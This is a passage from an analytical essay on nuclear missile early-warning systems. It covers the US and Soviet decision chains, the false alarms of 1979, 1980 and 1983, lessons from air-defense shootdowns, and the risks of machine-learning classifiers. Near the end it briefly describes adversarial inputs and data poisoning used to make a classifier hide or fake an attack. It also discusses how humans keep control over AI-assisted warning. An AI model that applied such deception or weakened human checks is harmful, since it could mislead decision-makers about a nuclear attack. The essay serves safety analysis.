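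The confidence statement can trigger fixed rules. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had to alert bomber crews on any indication of an attack. After two false alarms that month, commanders changed the rule. According to a Pentagon talking paper, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence, or until data directly from the sensors supported the warning.

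On 3 June 1980 the duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident by making sure everybody knew there was no attack. But any such conference required steps to protect the forces, whatever the officers in it believed, so Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. GAO lists another threat assessment conference on 6 June, but Hart and Goldwater do not. A Pentagon memo written the next day mentions only a missile display conference, so the senators are probably right.

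Hart and Goldwater wanted the officers who judged whether an attack was under way to remain separate from those who would respond to it. Everyone they asked agreed, though they found little formal study of the question. The 2011 instruction keeps the two roles separate in normal conditions. But if the responsible command cannot make an assessment, the task passes to Strategic Command, whose commander also advises the president on nuclear options.

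Only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president considers advice from people including the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the head of Strategic Command, other commanders and allies. Robert Gates, a White House official in 1979 and later defense secretary, wrote in a memoir that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

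| Stage | Time usually given | Who or what decides | How a mistake could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared detection | 25 to 30 minutes before an intercontinental missile lands | Algorithm; an operator may release the report | Harmless heat labeled as a launch |
| Radar detection | About 15 minutes before it lands | Algorithm and radar crew | Space debris labeled as a missile |
| Correlation | No public figure | Algorithm, fixed rules and officers | One missile shown as two tracks |
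| Launch point, impact area and number | Revised as data arrive | Algorithm | Impact area too wide; duplicate tracks counted |
| Confidence and conferences | Within minutes | NORAD's commander and other officers, under fixed rules | Officers rely on the same faulty display |
| Decision to respond | Three to seven minutes | President | Advice leaves out doubts about the data |

Most of these times come from the Cold War and apply when everything works. They also overlap, since officers would start a conference before the radars had detected anything.

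### The Soviet and Russian chain

The Soviet system had more levels between the sensors and the leadership. As Podvig reconstructs it, a satellite or radar center reported to the headquarters of the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defense Forces, which reported to the General Staff. The computer classified the alarm by size, from "a single target" to "a massive launch". Officers at each level could assess a warning, but the system probably sent some alarms all the way up automatically, ahead of the officers' assessments.

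After validating an alarm, the Soviet General Staff's duty officer would set up a conference call with the country's leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals. In peacetime the system could not physically transmit a launch order. The preliminary command removed that block but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to fire.

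The Soviet Union had a geographic reason to wait, besides expecting enough of its missiles to survive. It had no radars near the United States, so radar confirmation would have come too late to leave much time for a decision, and satellites could not change that. If the leaders were dead and communications had failed, a reserve command post could order a launch after nuclear explosions. Soviet officials discussed making this order automatic, but the documents Podvig cites indicate that they never operated the system that way.

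False data could also get through the Soviet chain. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode for a visiting official without telling headquarters. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed missiles would have landed.

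Russia's present procedure may differ. Its 2020 doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons after receiving "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Read literally, these terms would permit a response before any explosion. Podvig thinks Russia may intend the statements to make an attacker less certain, and that the reasons for waiting have not changed.

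### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario entered NORAD's live warning computer, and its displays showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because their direct links to the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. In a memo to President Carter, published in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown said the officers had judged the threat false in less than six minutes. Declassified material may contradict this. A National Security Archive summary reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that after eight minutes NORAD concluded an attack was under way. Brown wrote the memo to reassure the president, so his timing may be unreliable.

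The alarm on 3 June 1980 began when SAC's display showed 2 missiles launched from submarines, then 200. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles 12 minutes later, and shortly afterward 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed. Officers doubted the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and different command posts saw different attacks. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and stayed clear, so its staff could not see what they were sending. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

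On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States, then several more, for a total of five according to Chatham House. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, more suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach that rating in those conditions. Petrov also doubted that the United States would begin a war with so few missiles from a single base. He had no radar confirmation and knew the satellites were unreliable, so he reported a false alarm. Sunlight had reached the satellite's sensors at an awkward angle, and the software had processed the signal incorrectly.

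Accounts of the 1983 incident differ on what Petrov could see, how far the alarm went, and how much depended on him. Podvig writes that operators checked the satellite's visual picture and found no launch, while Chatham House says poor weather prevented a visual check. Chatham House is uncertain whether the system automatically sent the warning past Petrov, and says senior officials are generally understood not to have discussed it at the time. Podvig thinks the first alarm reached the General Staff automatically, as earlier alarms had, and that officers there would probably have recognized it as false without Petrov's report.

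Podvig's account is more convincing on the danger because it considers the later steps. Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would probably have led to at most a preliminary command, followed by a wait for explosions that would not have come. Petrov still made a good decision under pressure. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, which suggests his evidence seemed much less decisive to him at the time than it does now.

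In 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars worked correctly, but false data entered through the computers and communications equipment that handled their output. Using two kinds of sensor cannot prevent that sort of error. It helped that some sensor data also went directly to the command posts, without passing through NORAD's computers. Hart and Goldwater noted that only the satellites and the radars watching for submarine missiles had such links. Data from the other radars went only to NORAD, so officers elsewhere could not check NORAD's version against data received directly.

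NORAD fixed these faults by moving software testing to a separate $16 million site, changing the format of its test messages and adding a display of what it was sending out. But Brown told Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

### Machine learning and human control

The official descriptions of the US warning system cover signature matching, fixed rules for releasing reports and assessment by officers. They do not show machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, making the decisions at any of these steps. Hayes assumes that AI applications now supplement the system but does not identify any, so his assumption is weak evidence of what the military has deployed.

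Strategic Command's plans for AI are somewhat clearer. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command, told Congress in March 2025 that it would use AI and machine learning to help people decide faster, and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. He was speaking about nuclear command in general and did not commit the military to using machine learning for any particular step in attack assessment.

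Hayes cites an estimate that the satellite operators at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado see between 6 and 20 missiles in a quiet shift, while recent wars have involved hundreds in a day. Machine learning might help with this workload by sorting heat sources, identifying missile types or matching tracks faster than people can. But its training data for a large nuclear attack would have to come from tests, simulations and smaller wars, because no sensor has recorded such an attack. Chatham House warns that a system trained in one environment may not work in another. It accepts that programmers could teach software some of Petrov's reasoning, such as that five missiles are too few for a first strike, but doubts that they could anticipate every situation.

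Governments have promised more about the decision to use nuclear weapons than about the warning that leads to it. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" should cover attack assessment. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower. A US law passed the following month says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

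None of these commitments specifies how much time the person must have or what independent data they must be able to see. An officer who approved a computer's assessment after looking only at that computer's display could arguably satisfy the 2022 commitment. The statement by Biden and Xi would allow software to classify every track and estimate the size of an attack, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

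## Which lessons carry over to nuclear warning

The main objection to applying lessons from the shootdowns to nuclear warning is that warning officers report possible attacks but cannot launch weapons. Rogers judged what the aircraft was and gave the order to shoot. If a NORAD officer mistakes sunlight for a missile, other people have to accept the mistake before it can start a war.

Reporting a warning up the chain of command can itself trigger alert measures, though. In June 1980 an officer called a conference mainly to end a false alarm, and a command aircraft still took off, as the rules required. People higher in the chain also see less of the evidence. Rear Admiral Less approved the Vincennes engagement although he could not see the ship's tracks, and a president listening to a conference call would be in much the same position.

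Rogers was also defending his own ship, while a warning officer gains no safety from a hasty report. In nuclear warning, the pressure to act quickly falls on leaders who fear losing their weapons before they can use them. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that countries with this fear are more likely to accept risky automation. It cites research suggesting that Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack, and US officials more about a false alarm. China has since enlarged its arsenal, which may have eased its fear.

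Nuclear warning has more kinds of sensor and more layers of review than the Vincennes had. Satellites and ground radars track a missile separately, and War on the Rocks notes that NORAD considers their data in light of current intelligence before passing on its assessment. Having two kinds of sensor protects against a mistake by either one, but not against false data that enter the system after the sensors, as in 1979 and 1980. In a crisis, intelligence about a rival could also make a false alarm more believable.

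Most warning staff, unlike the crew of a ship in a gun battle, expect no attack, and this protects them from believing false alarms in peacetime. Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) warn in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* that people in a crisis fall back on mental shortcuts and gut feeling, which could remove the protection. But gut feeling can also help. Petrov said he had a "funny feeling" about the alarm he rejected in 1983, a year when Soviet leaders seriously feared an American attack.

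Nuclear warning is harder than air defense in one respect. Warning officers have no real nuclear attack to compare an alarm with, whereas Patriot crews see real aircraft every day and some have seen real missiles.

### Six candidate lessons

#### Labels persist

On the Vincennes, the label "F-14" stayed in use after a second query failed to confirm it. A NORAD assessment of "high confidence" could persist in the same way, because it too is a short phrase that other people act on without seeing the evidence behind it.

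In nuclear warning, new evidence should arrive at a predictable time. If satellites report an intercontinental missile and radars detect nothing when it should have come into view, officers have a clear reason to withdraw the warning. The Vincennes crew's procedure had no set point for such a check. The lessons from the Vincennes therefore carry over only in part. They apply most strongly to missiles fired from submarines near the coast, which could land before anyone had time to confirm the warning.

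#### Classification rules catch harmless objects

The lesson about broad criteria for identifying missiles applies strongly to nuclear warning. Patriot's programmers made its criteria broad so that it would not miss a missile, and the designers of nuclear warning systems have the same reason to accept false alarms. The moon, sunlight and falling space debris have all set off false warnings of attack.

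A descending jet can fly like a missile, but nothing in nature looks like 200 missiles rising from known bases, so there is little reason to worry that natural causes will imitate a large nuclear attack. A test scenario did imitate one in 1979, however. A rule that dismissed small numbers of missiles would also dismiss a real attack that used only a few.

The Army's later rules for Patriot show how hard it is to protect against a wrong classification. Brookings reports that crews may now engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. If it made either mistake today, the friendly jet would probably fall under automatic mode.

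#### Expectation distorts readings

This lesson is uncertain even for the Vincennes, since someone may simply have mistaken range for altitude. The evidence from Soviet intelligence is clearer. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB computer program that compared Soviet and American power and was meant to show leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted the leaders' belief that the United States wanted the ability to win with a first strike. The program's results then strengthened that belief.

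VRYAN would have misled Soviet leaders even if its calculations had been perfect, because people had distorted the data before entering them. An officer reading a satellite display has less freedom to distort the data, but still has to interpret unclear signals and decide how much confidence to report. The lesson applies only weakly in peacetime, when officers expect nothing to happen, and only partly in a crisis.

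#### Operators defer to machines or colleagues

The lesson about deference to machines carries over only in part. Warning officers have a good record of doubting their machines, as they did in 1979, 1980 and 1983, partly because they knew the equipment could fail. Horowitz and colleagues point out that people may trust a system in a crisis because it works well in peacetime, although its peacetime record is weak evidence of how it would perform in a crisis. Reducing false alarms is worthwhile, but it could leave officers with less practice at recognizing them.

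The lesson about deference to colleagues carries over strongly. On Vincennes, Golf Whiskey accepted a false report because he trusted the people who made it. A president would have even less chance to check an assessment, and would hear it from a general, perhaps without knowing how much of it came from a computer. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, makes this last point about AI in intelligence and surveillance systems outside the formal nuclear chain. A retired US Air Force general, he fears that such systems could give leaders false confidence in what they are told. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. That may be right, but they could still trust a general who passes that advice on.

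#### Cross-checks fail when they share data or lack a channel

Failures in passing data between systems have occurred in both settings, so this lesson carries over well. In 2003 the E-3 identified the F/A-18 as friendly, but that identification never reached Patriot's track of the aircraft. In 1980 one faulty chip at NORAD sent false missile counts to several command posts. The nuclear system was better protected than Patriot because some sensors also sent data directly to the command posts.

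Modernization could weaken that protection. Officers became suspicious in 1980 partly because different command posts saw different attacks. If software had combined everything into one shared picture, they might all have seen the same false attack. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of AI in US nuclear command, expects AI to help allies combine their data and confirm warnings faster, but warns that it could also spread false positives among them. (Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser, is not the Peter Hayes who obtained the 2011 instruction.)

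#### Short deadlines prevent checking

Air defense crews and presidents have similarly little time to decide. Rogers had less than four minutes, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one, and a president might have three to seven. But a captain who waits too long may lose the ship, whereas a president who waits could still retaliate with submarines, even after losing some land-based missiles.

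The president's deadline therefore depends partly on policy. Shanahan notes that leaders might have only minutes if they planned to launch on warning, but days or weeks in other situations. The lesson carries over only partly, because it applies strongly to a country that plans to launch before enemy warheads land but weakly to one that would wait. Some checks, such as reading an altitude or looking at data directly from the sensors, are quick enough for almost any deadline.

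### How other authors use the cases

Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, an article on the Stanley Center's website, uses both shootdowns to warn against trusting machines too much. The article wrongly says that Aegis on the Vincennes identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to object. People supplied the fighter label. If the Navy had based its training on Kania's account, crews would have learned to doubt a display that could have shown them their mistake. The warning fits Patriot better, and the article's advice to give crews several ways to check the facts would have helped in both cases.

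Horowitz and colleagues discuss only Patriot and treat automation bias as a factor in both shootdowns. They write that people kept the final decision to fire each time. That is true of the Tornado, but Patriot engaged the F/A-18 automatically, and trust in the computer only partly explains either shootdown. The paper's warning about nuclear systems is better supported, because it depends mostly on the 1983 alarm and the lack of data from real attacks.

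Kahn and colleagues note in their West Point study that senior commanders could cause harm by requiring too much trust in AI, even if operators had no automation bias. This fits the Tornado case well, since the crew followed the rules.

#### Ding on how the military buys software

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces both failures to "waterfall" development years before either crew fired. In this approach, the military and its contractor settle the requirements at the start, and operators try the product only near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much.

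The best evidence for this view concerns the altitude display on Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the mid-1970s, had served on warships in the Vietnam War and wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalled "literally screaming" at a boss about it. He also said the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours. More than a decade later, after the shootdown, Crowe recommended a similar feature.

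Congressional auditors, who finished their interviews four months before the shootdown, provided evidence that does not depend on Jaffe's memory. They found that crews in Aegis tests could work out the direction, timing and type of the simulated threats, so the tests could not show how well people would read the displays when an aircraft surprised them.

Ding's theory explains less about the other errors on Vincennes. No contractor told ships to label every track from Iran "assumed enemy". The missing display explains why nobody caught the false altitudes, but not what caused them. The theory fits Patriot better, because tests had revealed misclassifications before the war and the developers had not fully corrected them.

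Ding also describes Patriot's failure in 1991 to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in Patriot's software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long and gave the correction low priority. A fault that made a nuclear warning system miss an attack could stay hidden much longer, because no such system has ever faced a real nuclear attack.

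For the same reason, more feedback from operators would only partly help nuclear warning. Officers can tell engineers about confusing displays and false alarms, but none can describe a real attack. Ding also accepts that continuous software updates may be unsuitable for nuclear command. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, an Air Force software unit called Kessel Run repaired its flight-planning program within 12 hours with its users' help. A change made that quickly to a warning computer would be hard to test thoroughly. A better compromise would be to let officers try early prototypes away from the live system and then release changes slowly.

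#### Inevitable accidents or reliable organizations

Sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that some accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and one event quickly causes the next. *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (Rochlin, 1990) treated the shootdown as a failure of control in a complex military system. The theory fits the reused track number on the Vincennes. It also fits the F/A-18 case if interference between radars created a false missile.

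The view that such accidents are inevitable does not fit the Tornado shootdown well. The Army already knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, and Mode IV had failed in many exercises. Calling such an accident inevitable could give officials an excuse to leave known faults in place.

High reliability theory is more optimistic, holding that organizations can prevent most accidents if they train well, learn from mistakes and defer to experienced operators. Hays applies it to US nuclear command, where many steps require two or more people. The Army's failure to act on its own test results supports the theory. Vincennes fits it less well, because Golf Whiskey did defer to colleagues he considered reliable. Similarly, two-person rules can stop one officer from sending a message by mistake, but they do little if both believe the same false display.

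### What a learned classifier would change

A classifier built by machine learning stores its rules as a large set of numbers called weights. Rautenbach argues in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022) that such systems could reduce human error in nuclear decisions but also raise the risk of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

One drawback of a trained classifier is that people could not read the rule it applies. After the Tornado shootdown, the British board could examine Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) argues that training data and model weights can now conceal a similar mistake. Investigators could still run the classifier on thousands of simulated jets with broken transponders and count how many it misclassified as missiles. To fix a fault, however, engineers would probably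 have to retrain the model instead of just narrowing a speed limit, and then repeat all the tests because retraining might change its output in other cases.

Patriot's history shows that readable rules help only if someone acts on the flaws they reveal. A well-tested classifier could be safer than a readable rule whose flaws nobody had corrected.

#### Which data exist

Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent preemptive nuclear attack. Machine learning could still help with warning, because satellites have observed many real missile launches in tests and wars, and a classifier could learn from these to distinguish a rocket engine from sunlight on a cloud. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that some scholars expect better detection to give leaders more time to think.

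The shortage of data is much worse for judging whether a launch is part of an attack, or whether an attack is about to begin. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to respond to an attack it fears. Engineers could simulate both, but the classifier would then learn the engineers' assumptions about how an enemy behaves. Paul Scharre, one of the paper's authors, told Breaking Defense (2025) that self-driving cars have abundant real-world data and still make fatal mistakes.

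More capable models would not remove this problem. In 2025, Shanahan considered language models too brittle for intelligence analysis that might inform nuclear decisions. The models have improved greatly since then, but the data are still missing.

An enemy could also try to deceive a classifier. Horowitz and colleagues describe inputs designed to make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence, and "data poisoning", or tampering with the examples it learns from. A country planning an attack might use these methods to hide it, and a third party might use them to fake one. Engineers would have to test the classifier against deliberate deception as well as ordinary accidents.

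#### What a confidence score means

A classifier usually gives a confidence score with its answer, such as "99% missile". A 99% score is well calibrated if answers with that score are right 99% of the time. Engineers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

That average can hide the most important mistakes. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 judgments. In 990 routine cases it is 99% confident and right 99% of the time. In the other ten it is 90% confident but right only half the time, a gap of 40 percentage points. Its expected calibration error is

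0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004, or 0.4%

The classifier looks almost perfectly calibrated, although it is badly overconfident in the few difficult cases where officers most need help.

A classifier's score can also mislead when attacks are much rarer in reality than in its training data. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 99% then means the data are 99 times as likely in an attack as without one. In the earlier illustration, any one possible-threat display had about a 1 in 143,000 chance of being a real attack. Data with that score would raise the chance to only about 1 in 1,400, or 0.07%. Engineers could correct the score if they knew the base rate, but nobody knows it for nuclear attacks, and it changes in a crisis.

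People who label training data can introduce errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested models trained on human-labeled images. The models missed more targets when 20% of the reference examples contained a target than when 50% did. Their confidence was also less well calibrated than the labels they had learned from. The task was much simpler than missile warning and its targets were far more common, so the size of these effects may not carry over. But the results are a reason to test a classifier's confidence directly, even if its training data seem good.

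### Safeguards and their costs

The best-supported safeguard is to give every command post a separate link to some sensor data that have not passed through the shared software. Such links helped officers recognize the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that the person "in the loop" has traditionally had to verify and analyze warnings as well as decide whether to launch. Officers need separate data to verify a warning. The links cost money and require trained staff. They would also produce more disagreements between data sources during a real attack, when some sensors might already be damaged, so officers would need to practice resolving them quickly.

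Displays should also separate what a sensor measured from what the computer concluded. Petrov's screen showed "launch" and "missile strike". Horowitz and colleagues suggest that "flash", which is closer to what the satellite had detected, would have made him less likely to trust the computer too much. They acknowledge that the officer would then also have to interpret the flash.

The crew of the Vincennes had the correct altitudes and still got the trend wrong. A good display would therefore show the measurement, a simple description of how it is changing, and the computer's conclusion. This would take more space and reading time, so designers should test it with tired officers who do not know the scenario in advance.

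The warning display should also show when a check is not working, as with identification friend or foe (IFF) on Gettysburg, and when several reports depend on one source, as with the F-14 label on Vincennes. Software could list the original sensors with each warning and count reports from the same source only once. This would require changing many older systems, and officers could learn to ignore the notices if they constantly saw ones about minor faults.

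A learned classifier should run beside the existing rules for a long time before anyone relies on it. Engineers could record each disagreement and test the classifier on past false alarms, including the one caused by a test scenario in 1979. They should also report its accuracy separately for rare and difficult cases. Running two systems is expensive. Even a perfect record of rejecting false alarms would not show that the classifier could recognize a real attack.

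Training needs to include unannounced errors as well as simulated attacks. If every surprise in an exercise turned out to be a computer fault, officers would learn to dismiss real warnings. In their brief on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues also recommend qualification standards, with new qualifications where necessary after a system changes. They cite Boeing, which added flight-control software to the 737 Max without adequately explaining it to pilots. Exercises and qualification training both take officers away from their normal shifts. Realistic exercises also have to be kept off the live system, as the 1979 false alarm showed.

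Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. This would help a president who might otherwise count an AI summary and the report it summarized as two sources. But a president with a few minutes cannot study how a model works. Officials would have to explain its known weaknesses in exercises beforehand and give a short warning during an actual alarm.

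The most expensive safeguard is more time to decide. Larry Lewis of CNA recommends "tactical patience", which means letting an unmanned system move closer to a possible threat, at the risk of losing it, before anyone fires. Nuclear warning crews can't send a machine for a closer look. A country can gain time only by having weapons and communications that would survive an attack, such as submarines at sea, and by planning to wait. Leaders would also have to accept that they might lose some land-based missiles.

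Some leaders may prefer less human control. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, and varied how Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons. They found some, though inconsistent, evidence that a threat to let an automated system launch was more credible or effective than one that left the decision to people. A government that wanted this advantage would have a reason to remove the checks that could stop a false alarm.
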